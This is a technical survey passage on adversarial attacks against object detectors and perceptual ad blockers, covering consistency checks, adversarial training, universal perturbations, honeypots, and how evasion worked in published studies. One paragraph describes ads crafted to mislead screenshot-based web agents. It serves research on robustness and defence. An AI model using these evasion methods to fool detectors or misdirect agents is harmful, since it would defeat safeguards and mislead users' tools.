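Xie and colleagues' 2017 transfer table had suggested the same pattern with far smaller perturbations. Li, Chen and Hu also found it in detectors they had trained to resist attacks, where perturbations transferred more easily between Faster R-CNN, FCOS (a one-stage detector) and DN-DETR than between two backbones.

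Nazeri and colleagues report "limited" transfer from DETR to a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. They measure transfer by dividing the target's loss of mAP by the source's. The one-step sign attack scored 67% and projected gradient descent 55%, from which they conclude that the simpler attack transfers better. But projected gradient descent reduced mAP more on both models. It lowered DETR's by 32.5 points and Faster R-CNN's by about 18, while the sign attack lowered them by 12.7 and about 8.5.

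### Flagging pictures on which two models disagree

A car may already run a detector and a segmenter on the same camera image. Chen and colleagues propose comparing the two. A box and a mask match if they have the same label and an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. With M matches, the consistency score comes to

C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

where the Ns are the numbers of objects each model reports. If the detector reports ten objects, the segmenter eight, and seven match, C is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes them report 40 and 12 objects with three matches, C falls to 0.12. The system flags any picture below a chosen threshold.

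Chen and colleagues found that the best pairs of models shared a type of backbone, although one would expect different backbones to work better, since an attack on one model would leave the other working. These pairs reached an AUC (the chance that a random clean picture scores higher than a random attacked one) of 99.9%. The perturbation fooled both models, but they detected different nonexistent objects in different places. Pairs with unrelated backbones had a lower AUC, though still above 85%.

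These results are for a strong perturbation. Attacks are harder to detect as the budget shrinks, but even at 4/255 Faster R-CNN lost over a third of its mAP. The check runs at 20 frames per second, so flagging 1% of clean frames would cause a false alarm every five seconds on average.

An attacker who knows about the check has to fool both models in the same way. Chen and colleagues tried attacking the sum of the two losses, and then added a term that rewards similarity between the two models' proposals:

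| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmenter mAP | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmenter only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, with the similarity term | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The AUC was still 0.95 when the similarity term had nearly all the weight, which is encouraging. But the scores in this table match RetinaNet with PVT and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50, which have different backbones, so the recommended kind of pair seems not to have been tested against the adaptive attack. That kind of pair could be easier to fool consistently, since one change to the features would affect both models in related ways.

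The similarity term is also an indirect way to evade the check, because it compares proposals before NMS and the score counts matches afterwards. A more natural attack would pick one false list of objects, y′, and push both models towards it:

minimise L_det(x + δ, y′) + L_seg(x + δ, y′), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If both models output y′, C is 1 even when y′ is wrong. In a scene with ten objects, for example, y′ could leave out one pedestrian and list the other nine correctly. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. They maximised the models' errors without specifying what the errors should be, which tends to produce output that is obviously wrong. Making two models produce the same error is harder than fooling one, but their joint attack shows that a single perturbation can control both to a large extent. The check is probably good at catching careless attacks, but it hasn't been shown to catch attacks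 designed to make both models give the same wrong output.

They also drove a test car towards a printed stop sign made with ShapeShifter and designed to fool only the detector. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmenter still recognised it, and the check raised an alarm.

### Training detectors on attacked pictures

Adversarial training tries to make the detector itself resistant. At each step, the training program computes a perturbation that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. Li, Chen and Hu, whose study appeared in a journal in 2025, give the clearest figures for faint perturbations on COCO. The attack was projected gradient descent on the classification loss, with a budget of 4/255 and full access to the trained detector:

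| Detector | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Hardened, clean | Hardened, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 40.5 | 0.0 | 29.9 | 14.8 |
| FCOS | 41.9 | 0.5 | 30.5 | 15.5 |
| DN-DETR | 41.4 | 0.1 | 31.8 | 16.8 |

Hardening lowered scores on clean pictures by about ten points, and the attack still halved the remaining score. The three designs had similar scores, but the choice of backbone made a difference. These detectors started from a ResNet-50 already adversarially trained as an image classifier. With an ordinary ResNet-50, DN-DETR scored 28.4 on clean pictures and 11.0 under attack. A newer backbone, ConvNeXt, raised the two scores to 34.2 and 19.9. Jayasundara and colleagues attacked only ordinary models, so it is unknown whether hardened transformers would also resist an attack on their attention.

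Li, Chen and Hu also retested earlier defences, including RobustDet, which uses different weights for pictures it classifies as attacked. Its reported average precision under attack was 41.5, but the earlier tests had used steps as large as the whole perturbation budget. With steps a quarter of that size, the score was 0.7, because the part that recognises attacks missed the small updates. Chen and colleagues compared their consistency check with this defence, so beating RobustDet is weak evidence that the check works.

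Training against faint noise doesn't reliably protect against patches and printed clothing. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors on both at once, adding small patches at the places where the gradient was largest and faint noise everywhere else. They recomputed the attacks against each finished detector. These are average precision scores for people, at an IoU of 0.5:

| Detector | Training | Held patch | Textured clothing | Camouflage clothing |
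|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Faint noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Noise and patches | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Faint noise | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | Noise and patches | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

The combined training lowered Faster R-CNN's score on clean photographs of pedestrians only from 96.2 to 95.4. People are easy to detect in those photographs, so the drop is probably larger on a varied collection such as COCO.

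A different approach limits how fast the network's output can change. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, rebuilt the one-stage detector SSD so that most layers can't enlarge a change in their input, and combined a looser version of this with adversarial training. They used a Euclidean budget of 5, which on a picture of 300 by 300 pixels is a typical change of about 1% of the brightness range per value. With full gradients and 40 to 100 steps, the attacks gave these scores at an IoU of 0.5:

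| Detector | Clean | Classification loss | Box loss | Dense Adversary Generation | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial training | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| Both methods | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

Training had used only the classification and box losses. The combination scored up to 15 points higher on attacks not used in training. But an attacker with white-box access can try all the attacks and keep the most effective one, and against such an attacker the combination is slightly worse, with a lowest score of 13.2 compared with 15.1.

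Lébé and colleagues didn't try the method on detection transformers because no one yet knows how to put such a limit on self-attention. Each attention score is a product of a query and a key, so doubling both quadruples the score, and no fixed limit holds for every input.

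## Ad blockers that classify logos and single images

Online advertising involves publishers, ad networks, advertisers and users. A publisher runs a website and reserves space on its pages for ads. It usually lets an ad network, such as Google AdSense, sell that space to advertisers and choose which ads appear. The ad often loads in an iframe, a separate page embedded in the publisher's page. The browser keeps the two apart, so the publisher can't alter the ad and the ad network can't alter the rest of the page.

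Most ad blockers recognise ads by their web addresses and page code, using lists of rules that volunteers maintain. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of ads disguised as news articles, also used the two best-known lists, EasyList and uBlock Origin's, to find its ads. An ad network can get round a rule by moving its ads to a new address, and a volunteer then has to write another.

In *The Future of Ad Blocking*, Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017) proposed perceptual ad blocking, in which a program recognises ads by their appearance, as a way out of this arms race. American and European law requires ads to be recognisable to people, so such a program should be hard to evade legally. Many ads also carry the AdChoices logo, which the industry uses to mark ads based on a person's browsing. The logo is a small icon, sometimes with the word "AdChoices" beside it. Storey and colleagues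 argued that the industry would need to approve a new disclosure standard to defeat a blocker that detects such marks.

That argument assumes that software can recognise any logo that people can. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption on seven classifiers in *Ad-versarial* and found a way to evade all of them.

### Three designs, all on the user's computer

Perceptual ad blockers differ in how much of the page they classify at once. An element-based blocker checks individual pieces of the page for disclosures. Storey and colleagues' prototype, Ad-Highlighter, compares each image in the page's code with the AdChoices logo and blocks the iframe around any image that matches. A frame-based blocker classifies larger pieces as they appear on screen, such as the contents of an iframe. *PERCIVAL*, by Din, Tigas and colleagues, presents a blocker of the same name that they built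 into the Chromium and Brave browsers. It belongs to the frame-based group, although it classifies single images just before the browser displays them. A page-based blocker runs an object detector on a screenshot of the whole page.

All three designs run in the user's browser because they have to examine each page as it loads and change what the user sees. Anyone who installs the blocker also gets the model, so an ad network's engineers have white-box access. They can compute gradients and test an altered ad for as long as they like before releasing it, while the blocker has to classify the ad almost immediately.

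Publishers and ad networks also have a commercial reason to keep their changes invisible, because most visitors don't use a perceptual blocker and a spoiled page would annoy them. Tramèr and colleagues point out that ad blocking is an exception to a common objection to research on adversarial examples, that real attackers have no need to keep to a tiny perturbation budget. Here the attacker starts with a particular ad and wants it to look the same.

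### The classifiers before and after an attack

Tramèr and colleagues collected their test data from ten popular news sites, including CNN, Reddit and the Guardian. They took every image under 50 kilobytes and counted 864, though the figures in their tables add up to 865. Of these, 41 were AdChoices logos, and 17 of the logos included the word as well as the icon. They also took screenshots of 59 iframes, of which 39 held ads and 29 showed the logo.

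| Classifier | What it looks for | Missed | False alarms | Change that evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Logo | 33 of 41 | 0 of 824 | Not attacked |
| Average hashing | Logo | 3 of 41 | 3 of 824 | Up to 3 empty rows or columns |
| SIFT | Logo with text | 0 of 17 | 2 of 824 | Euclidean size up to 1.5 |
| Text reader | Logo with text | 1 of 17 | 0 of 824 | Euclidean size up to 2.0 |
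| YOLOv3 | Logo in a frame | 5 of 29 | 0 of 20 | 4/255 per pixel |
| ResNet | Any ad in a frame | 21 of 39 | 0 of 20 | 2/255 per pixel |
| Percival | Large ads in a frame | 3 of 33 | 2 of 7 | 2/255 per pixel |

The reported success rate was 100% for all six attacks. Exact matching, which compares each image with 12 stored logos, was included only to show that it is inadequate. It missed four out of five logos because websites use so many slight variations.

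The samples are small. The ResNet had already missed 21 of the 39 ads, so an attacker had only 18 left to hide. Even 18 successes out of 18 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 85%. Percival's two false alarms out of seven are consistent with any rate from about 4% to 71%. This uncertainty matters less for the attacks than it would elsewhere, because an ad network can test each altered ad on its own copy of the blocker and try again if the first attempt fails.

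### Making a logo unreadable

Ad-Highlighter can use optical character recognition to find the word "AdChoices". Tramèr and colleagues attacked this recurrent text recognizer with a version of the CTC-loss method that Song and Shmatikov had used on Tesseract. An ad network's task is easier in one respect, because it only needs the recognizer to output something other than "AdChoices", and nobody will see that output, whereas Song and Shmatikov had to produce a particular wrong word. In a similar demonstration on Facebook's ad label, the recognizer read "Sponsored" as "8parisared".

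The logo's small size makes the attack harder. If many tiny changes add up to a large effect, an attacker with fewer pixels has to change each one more. In a greyscale logo of 80 by 15 pixels, a Euclidean change of 2.0 spread evenly changes each of the 1,200 pixels by about 0.058, or 15/255. In a banner of 300 by 250 pixels, a change of similar Euclidean size, 2.1, changes each pixel by only 2/255. The attacks on whole ads could therefore be much fainter than those on logos. The altered logos still look almost normal, with slight smudges around the letters.

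This attack would have affected few real users, because Ad-Highlighter's text reader is off by default. The text reader takes about a tenth of a second per image, which adds up to 14 seconds on some websites.

### Attacking SIFT without a gradient

SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, is an older image-matching algorithm with no trained weights. It finds distinctive points in an image, called keypoints, and describes the pattern around each with 128 numbers. To compare an image with a stored logo, it takes each keypoint in the image and finds the two most similar keypoints in the logo, the closest at distance d₁ and the second closest at d₂. The keypoint counts as a match if d₁/d₂ is below a threshold, meaning the first is clearly closer than the second. An image with enough matches counts as a logo.

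An attacker wants to reduce the number of matches, but that number is a poor guide for a search. It stays the same under most small changes, then suddenly drops by one. Tramèr and colleagues replaced it with a smoother quantity:

L = Σ d₂/d₁, summed over the keypoints that currently match

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a keypoint has distances of 40 and 100. Its ratio is 0.4, so it matches and adds 2.5 to L. If a change to the image raises d₁ to 50, the keypoint still matches but adds only 2.0, and this decrease in L measures the search's progress. At a d₁ of 70, the ratio is 0.7, so the keypoint no longer matches and drops out of the sum.

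This loss is still hard to differentiate, so they used black-box optimisation, which needs only the value of the loss. One common method tries n random noise patterns uᵢ, adding and subtracting a small multiple σ of each, and estimates the gradient as

g = (1/2nσ) Σᵢ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ

If adding a pattern gives a loss of 9.6 and subtracting it gives 10.3, the estimated direction moves the image towards that pattern. Averaging over many patterns gives a usable direction but requires running SIFT many times for each step, which an attacker with a local copy of the blocker can do. The attack on SIFT succeeded within a smaller budget than the attack on the text reader, so the lack of a usable gradient gave SIFT little protection.

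Some of the altered logos fooled both SIFT and the text reader, although each logo was computed to fool only one of them. This transfer is surprising because the two programs work very differently, but the evidence is limited to a few published examples, with no transfer rate.

### Empty rows for average hashing

By default, Ad-Highlighter uses average hashing, which reduces an image to a short string of bits. It shrinks the image to a coarse grid of grey cells and records a 1 for each cell brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. Two images match if their strings are nearly the same.

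Faint noise hardly affects the result. If no pixel changes by more than 0.01, no cell's brightness changes by more than 0.01, and few cells are that close to the average. But the method is very sensitive to where the cells fall. For example, a strip of eight pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 shrinks to four cells of 0, 1, 0, 1, which give the bits 0101. Adding two white pixels on the left stretches each cell over two and a half pixels, so the cells become 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and half of the bits change, giving 1001.

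Tramèr and colleagues therefore added up to three transparent rows and columns to the edge of the logo. The altered logo looks identical to the original when placed over an ad. The attack uses no gradient, and in this case a limit on how much each pixel may change would have been the wrong measure of what people notice.

Ad-Highlighter can also fail without an attack on its classifier. CNN's website stored several versions of the logo in one image file and used page code to show one at a time, a common way to reduce the number of downloads. Ad-Highlighter examined the whole file and didn't recognise the logo. Classifying the page as it appears on screen avoids this problem but makes the blocker depend more on its classifier.

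### Altering the ad itself

The three frame-based classifiers are neural networks with usable gradients, and standard attacks such as projected gradient descent worked on all of them. One is a YOLOv3 object detector that Tramèr and colleagues trained to find the AdChoices logo in a screenshot of an iframe. Another, a ResNet based on research by Hussain and colleagues, classifies the whole ad by its general appearance.

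Percival was closer to practical use, with a convolutional network that is under 2 megabytes and takes about 11 milliseconds per image. Din and colleagues reported that its decisions agreed with EasyList's on 96.76% of 6,930 images. It did less well on Facebook, where ads look much like ordinary posts. Its accuracy there was 92%, but blocking nothing would have scored 84%, since most of the content wasn't advertising. Percival missed 106 of 354 ads and blocked 68 of 1,830 other items.

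In the introduction to the May 2019 version of their paper, Din and colleagues argued that an ad "would need to be distorted significantly" to evade such a blocker. Such distortion could put off the ad's intended audience and might break the law. If this were true, perceptual ad blocking would have a lasting advantage, because the attacker would have to damage the ad to get it shown.

The measurements contradict the claim about significant distortion. A change of at most 2/255 per pixel, less than 1% of the brightness range, was enough to hide ads from Percival. The ad looks the same to a person and its disclosure is still legible, so Tramèr and colleagues argue that the change breaks no rule on deceptive advertising. Later in the same 2019 paper, Din and colleagues call adversarial machine learning the most potent threat to perceptual ad blocking. The introduction to a later version of the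 paper omits the distortion claim.

Attacks that work on a saved image sometimes fail in the real program, because resizing or decoding blurs the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues checked this by building a web page and opening it in Percival's modified browser. The browser blocked two ordinary ads but displayed the altered one. This single demonstration shows that the attack did not work only on their screenshots.

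Percival reads each image before the browser applies the page's styling, so, as Din and colleagues point out, a publisher can't fool it by laying a pattern over someone else's ad. This doesn't protect against the ad network, which supplies the image file and controls every pixel.

The altered images may not fool other blockers. When Din and colleagues trained a different network, MobileNetV2, on Percival's data, it classified all the altered images correctly. But those images were made to fool only Percival, and attacks designed to transfer between networks might have done better.

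### Honeypots

A publisher may want to identify visitors who use an ad blocker, so it can ask them to turn it off or refuse them access. Filter lists stop the browser from requesting ads, which can reveal the blocker. A perceptual blocker lets the browser download everything as usual, so the requests to the publisher's server look normal.

The publisher can instead add a honeypot, a harmless element that the blocker mistakes for an ad. A script on the page checks whether the element is still there, and if it is gone, the visitor is probably using a blocker. Publishers already used fake ads in this way to detect blockers based on filter lists.

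To make a honeypot for a perceptual blocker, the attacker raises the "ad" or "logo" score of something that is neither. For the text reader, this means lowering the CTC loss for the text "AdChoices". For SIFT, it means lowering the ratio d₁/d₂ of keypoints that don't yet match. Tramèr and colleagues aimed for nearly uniform rectangles that blend into the page. One honeypot for SIFT, published with their code, is almost invisible, but nearly opaque black rectangles worked best for the text reader and the ResNet.

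An attack on average hashing needs no search. The hash records only which cells are brighter than the average, so a logo faded almost to white has the same bits as the original. For example, cells with brightness 0.99, 1, 0.99, 1 give 0101, as do cells with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1.

There are only examples of honeypots against the logo and frame classifiers, not success rates. A rate would mean little here because a publisher needs only one honeypot that works and can put it on every page, whereas an ad network has to alter every new ad. In their reply to an earlier version of the attack, Din and colleagues noted that one of the supposedly harmless images that Percival had blocked was just white space. If Percival blocks blank images anyway, a publisher could use one as a honeypot instead of making an adversarial image.

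Even so, a honeypot reveals the blocker only if the page's script can detect that the element is gone. Storey and colleagues expected blockers to avoid detection, because an extension has more power over the page than the page's script does. The extension can remove an element and replace the browser functions that the script uses to inspect the page, so that they return the original version.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the publisher's script could respond by printing a function's code to check whether the extension has replaced it. The extension can replace the printing function as well, but the script can then open a new iframe, which comes with fresh copies of the browser's functions, and use those. The extension then has to intercept every new iframe. Imitating so many functions would slow the browser down, and the delay could reveal the blocker. Tramèr and colleagues consider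 it very hard, and perhaps impossible, for an extension to stay hidden.

A blocker built into the browser has an easier task because it can change what appears on screen without changing the page that the script inspects. Percival can erase an image's pixels, so a honeypot could fool its classifier without the publisher learning anything. The honeypot would be more useful if Percival also closed the gap left by the image, an option Din and colleagues mention, because the script could then detect that other elements had moved.

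### Ads in sound and text

AdblockRadio is a radio player that turns down the volume or changes station when it detects an ad. It can't identify ads by their web addresses, because the ads and the programme arrive in the same audio stream. Instead, it divides the stream into four-second segments, summarises the frequencies in each, and uses a feed-forward (non-recurrent) network to classify the segment as speech, music or advertising. Every step is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues used projected gradient descent to alter the raw sound and lower its "ad" score. The altered ads in AdblockRadio's own demonstration podcast completely escaped detection. The signal-to-noise ratio was 37 dB, so the added noise had about a seventieth of the ad's amplitude and was almost inaudible. Szurley and Kolter had needed louder noise to make DeepSpeech output a chosen phrase, plausibly because hiding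 an ad only requires changing its label to speech or music. But Tramèr and colleagues tested only one podcast, and they fed the altered sound directly to the program rather than through a loudspeaker or a radio broadcast.

Ads can also appear inside a chatbot's answers, where the blocker has to classify text. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) tested detectors by rewriting the ads in 1,904 answers in styles an advertiser might use to avoid detection. The detectors' success varied considerably with the style. The rewrites used no gradients, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work against an attacker who searched for the most effective wording.

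## An ad blocker that searches a screenshot of the whole page

Blockers that classify logos or single frames still find them through the page's code, which a publisher can write to mislead the blocker. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Facebook kept changing the code behind the "Sponsored" label on its ads. It also put hidden copies of the label into ordinary posts so that blockers would remove those posts too. The pages looked the same as before, so people without a blocker noticed nothing.

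A blocker can avoid these tricks by ignoring the code and searching a screenshot of the finished page. In 2018, the makers of the browser extension Adblock Plus announced Sentinel, a prototype neural network that looked for ads in screenshots of Facebook. They asked users to help train it by sending in screenshots of their own news feeds.

### A stand-in for Sentinel

Adblock Plus hadn't released Sentinel's network, so Tramèr and colleagues trained a detector of the same design, YOLOv3. They used screenshots of news sites because they couldn't collect enough of Facebook. One team member trained the detector without communicating with those developing the attacks, so nobody could tailor the detector to the attacks.

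A program generated the training data. It visited articles on news sites from the G20 countries, used ordinary filter lists to find the ads and replaced each one with a plain coloured box. It then filled the boxes with pictures from a collection of about 64,000 ads, so one page could yield several screenshots with different ads. The training set had 2,901 screenshots, of which 2,600 contained ads.

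The detector reached a mean average precision of 87.28 on 50 screenshots from ten sites that were not in its training data. On the 20 screenshots of news sites that Tramèr and colleagues later used to test some of their attacks, it found 24 of 30 ads and raised two false alarms. It took about two thirds of a second per screenshot on an ordinary processor.

To see what the detector relied on, they computed the gradient of its output with respect to every pixel and plotted the size of each derivative. The largest values lay around the ads, not inside them. The detector seemed to recognise an ad mainly by its position in the page's layout, whereas a person would look at its content. The training method may have encouraged this, because the program kept putting different pictures into the same slots.

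Tramèr and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. The gradient shows where small changes matter most, which isn't quite the same as what the detector relies on. A more direct test would put a news photograph in an ad slot and check whether the detector still reports an ad. Sentinel itself may have learned something different, since ads on Facebook have much the same layout as ordinary posts.

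### Nobody controls the whole page

An attacker on an ordinary image classifier controls every pixel of the input. On a web page, the publisher and the ad network each control only their own part, and each has to prepare its changes without knowing what the other will supply. A publisher writes an article before the network chooses ads for it, and a network sends the same ad to many sites.

As with printed patches, the solution is to average the loss over many possible cases, which here are different pages and ads.

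Computing a separate perturbation for each combination of page and ad would also be impractical, since 1,000 pages and 1,000 ads make a million combinations. The attacker therefore needs a single universal perturbation. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017) had introduced the idea, showing that one faint pattern could make a classifier mislabel most natural images. Such patterns also worked well on networks other than the one used to compute them.

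To find a universal perturbation, the attacker collects example pages x₁, x₂ and so on, and looks for the δ that does best on all of them together:

minimise over δ the sum, over pages i, of L( xᵢ with δ applied )

Applying δ can mean adding it to part of the page or replacing that part with it. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient for every page and sums the gradients. The attacker then tests the resulting δ on pages left out of the search.

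Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had studied universal perturbations mainly to learn about the geometry of classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues say they were the first to propose using them for large-scale attacks. Others have since extended the idea to text classification, image retrieval and object detection, according to *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026).

### A loss over 10,647 boxes

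YOLOv3 produces the same number of candidate boxes for every picture. It divides a picture of 416 by 416 pixels into three grids, with 13, 26 and 52 cells on each side, and predicts three boxes per cell. That makes 3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647 boxes. The blocker keeps the boxes whose confidence is above a threshold τ, here 0.5.

To hide ads, the attacker has to bring every box below the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues use this loss, where c_b is the confidence of box b:

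L_hide = Σ_b max( c_b − (τ − κ), 0 )

The slack κ is a safety margin. To create a false alarm, the attacker raises the confidences instead:

L_false = Σ_b max( τ + κ − c_b, 0 )

Suppose there are only three boxes and κ is 0.1. The hiding loss then counts whatever lies above 0.4, and the false-alarm loss counts whatever is missing below 0.6:

| Confidence | Hiding loss | False-alarm loss |
|---|---|---|
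| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The blocker already ignores the second box because its score of 0.45 is below the 0.5 threshold, but the box still adds 0.05 to the hiding loss. A slightly different page could push the score above 0.5, so the attack keeps lowering it until it reaches 0.4. The box then drops out of the sum, much as misclassified proposals do in Dense Adversary Generation.

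How far the attacker must reduce the loss depends on the goal. Hiding an ad requires suppressing every box that would detect it, because the blocker finds the ad if even one remains. A false alarm needs only one box with a confidence above 0.5. If nearly all the boxes start with a confidence close to zero, the false-alarm loss starts at about 10,647 × 0.6, or 6,400, and the attack can succeed with almost all of that loss remaining.

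### Masks, strips and footers

The publisher can't edit an ad inside its iframe but can lay something over it. Tramèr and colleagues used the page's styling rules to cover the entire page with a nearly transparent mask that lets clicks through to the links below. The mask changes the ad's pixels in the screenshot, so the publisher effectively controls the detector's whole input.

The mask is 99% transparent, so each pixel on the screen becomes

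0.99 × page + 0.01 × mask

No pixel can change by more than 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. A white pixel under a black part of the mask drops from 255 to about 252, which a reader won't notice.

A mask the size of the page would be a large file and would fit only one screen size. Tramèr and colleagues therefore computed a 20-kilobyte tile that repeats across the page. Each pixel of the tile appears in many places, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at all those places, multiplied by 0.01 to account for the tile's transparency.

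They computed the tile on 200 screenshots of news sites and tested it on 20 screenshots from other sites with other ads. The detector found 24 of the 30 ads without the mask and none with it. Hiding 24 out of 24 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 88%. The mask also kept working in Chrome when they scrolled the page or resized the window.

These are the results of the main attacks on the page detector:

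| Attacker | Change | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Transparent mask over the page | 20 screenshots of news sites | All ads missed |
| Publisher | Strip below the ad, up to 3/255 per pixel | BBC pages | 100% success |
| Publisher | Visible footer | 20 screenshots of news sites | False alarm on 19 |
| Publisher | Small element in the page header | BBC pages | False alarm on all |
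| Ad network | Mask on the ads, up to 4/255 per pixel | BBC pages | 95% or 100% success |

A second transparent mask made the detector detect enormous ads that didn't exist, or miss the real ones. A blocker that acted on the false detections would remove much of the page, and its users might then switch it off.

An overlay on the whole page is easy to spot in the code, and a blocker could delete it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tried a less obvious attack on BBC pages. They altered a strip of white background, 1,020 pixels wide and 40 high, just below an ad. The strip covers about 2% of a full-size screenshot and doesn't overlap the ad, but it hid the ad from the detector. This fits the evidence that the detector uses an ad's surroundings. The strip works only on pages with a similar layout, which is a small drawback for a publisher whose pages all look alike.

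The footer and the header element are honeypots, which reveal that a visitor has an ad blocker. The footer is opaque and visible, but a strange pattern at the bottom of a page probably wouldn't bother many readers.

The paper gives two success rates for the ad network's attack, 95% in a table and 100% in the text. Either would be good enough for an ad network, and the difference may be a single page, since the BBC test set had 20 screenshots.

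An ad network would prefer one mask that hides all its ads on every site. Tramèr and colleagues found such a mask hard to make and attribute this to the detector's reliance on layout, though they don't report how often it worked. Their explanation is plausible, because an ad's surroundings hardly vary across BBC pages, so the mask has to outweigh the same cues each time, whereas other sites have different layouts, which the ad network can't change. The publisher's transparent mask covers the surroundings as well as the ad, which may be why one mask was enough for so many sites.

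The ad network could work within this limit by computing a separate mask for each large site and using it on every ad it sends there. A thousand sites would need a thousand masks, rather than one for each combination of page and ad.

### One user's picture can remove another's post

The strip below the BBC ad changed the detector's output for a region that the strip didn't touch. The same effect lets one user of a website get another user's post blocked.

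YOLOv3 passes the picture through many convolutional layers. Each number in the first layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels, but later layers combine numbers from wider and wider areas, so a box's confidence can depend on pixels far outside the box. This makes the detector more accurate on ordinary pictures, because an object's surroundings help to identify it.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the attack with two imaginary Facebook users, Jerry and Tom. Jerry uploads a picture that appears next to Tom's post. Before uploading it, Jerry picks a candidate box that covers Tom's post, computes the gradient of the box's confidence with respect to the picture's pixels, and changes those pixels to raise the confidence. The blocker then classifies Tom's post as an ad and removes it for everyone who uses that blocker.

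The evidence is one example on what Tramèr and colleagues describe as a mock Facebook screenshot, and they report no success rate. On the real site, Jerry's picture would also have to work after Facebook compressed it and appear in the right place relative to Tom's post. The underlying weakness is still real, because websites and browsers carefully prevent one user's content from altering another's, while a blocker is allowed to alter anything on the page. If content in one region can change how the blocker's detector classifies another, the blocker breaks that separation.

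Storey and colleagues had earlier suggested that a blocker could identify an ad by simulating a click on its label and checking whether the link led to a page about advertising. This power is even riskier, because an attacker could flood a website with traffic by posting a link that many users' blockers would click. Tramèr and colleagues wrote an ordinary Facebook post that linked to a page titled "Sponsored", and the prototype Ad-Highlighter clicked the link. The attack failed only because Facebook sends outgoing links through a checking page, and Ad-Highlighter happened not to follow that redirection.

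Classifying each post separately would stop Jerry's attack, since the classifier's input would then contain only Tom's post. But the blocker would have to use the page's code to find where each post begins and ends, and Facebook could again mislead it through that code.

The same weakness affects software agents that use websites by looking at screenshots. Navot's *Magnetic Ads* shows that an ad can mislead the part of such an agent that locates buttons and other elements, even on a website the user trusts. One version of the attack hides its perturbation in an ad that looks normal to people. This could do more harm than fooling an ad blocker, because an agent may click on whatever it finds.

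### Are ad blockers at a lasting disadvantage?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that visual ad blockers face essentially the worst conditions a classifier can have. The attacker has a copy of the blocker and plenty of time, and benefits from both kinds of error, because missed ads earn money and false alarms expose the blocker or break the page.

The last point rules out some defences that would help elsewhere. Even if a blocker can detect that someone has tampered with a page, for example by comparing two models as Chen and colleagues did for driving scenes, it still has to decide what to remove. If it removes everything suspicious, a publisher can deliberately trigger the detector and ruin the page for people who use the blocker. If it leaves suspicious content alone, a tampered ad gets through. A car that detects tampering can slow down or alert the driver, but an ad blocker has no such safe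 option.

Monitoring queries doesn't help either. Some services look for the long series of similar queries that a black-box attack requires, but an ad network can test its own copy of a blocker, where nobody else can see the queries.

Adversarial training has made more progress since 2019, though it takes a lot of computation. The detectors that Li, Chen and Hu trained this way kept about half their mAP under perturbations of up to 4/255, while ordinary detectors lost nearly all of theirs. The attacks that hid ads from the page detector all stayed within that limit, and a universal perturbation is usually weaker than one computed for a particular picture. An adversarially trained ad detector might therefore resist the transparent mask fairly well, but none of these researchers tested one.

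But hardening also makes a detector less accurate on clean pictures, so an ad blocker would miss more ads and damage more pages even when no one is attacking it. The publisher also doesn't have to stay within 4/255, because a footer can be plainly visible without annoying anyone. If the blocker's developers retrain their model on the latest attacks, the publisher can compute new ones, which usually takes far less effort than the retraining.

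Researchers have also tried classifiers that use a page's structure, the web addresses it requests and the behaviour of its scripts, rather than images alone. They hope attackers will find these features harder to change. *You Only Perturb Once* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested four such classifiers against a universal attack. One of them, PageGraph, also uses features from an image classifier.

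The attack, called YOPO, doesn't need the blocker's weights. It runs the blocker on many pages, records which requests the blocker classifies as ads or trackers, and trains a surrogate model on those classifications. It then uses projected gradient descent on the surrogate to find one set of changes for all ads. In one example, the changes add ten nodes to the graph that represents the page, lengthen the web address by nine characters and put a semicolon in it. A semicolon is either present or absent, so the attack has to convert the gradient's fractional changes into yes-or-no choices. It also assigns a penalty to each change and avoids those likely to break the page.

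| Blocker | Attack success | After a countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| AdGraph | 92.27% | 40.41% |
| WebGraph | 71.50% | 48.55% |
| AdFlush | 61.91% | 42.74% |
| PageGraph | 85.81% | 64.51% |

The attack took 32 seconds to compute and disrupted 14 of 400 pages. An older method, which handles one request at a time, needed nearly 14 minutes per request. Pages average 8.6 such requests, so the older method would take about two hours per page.

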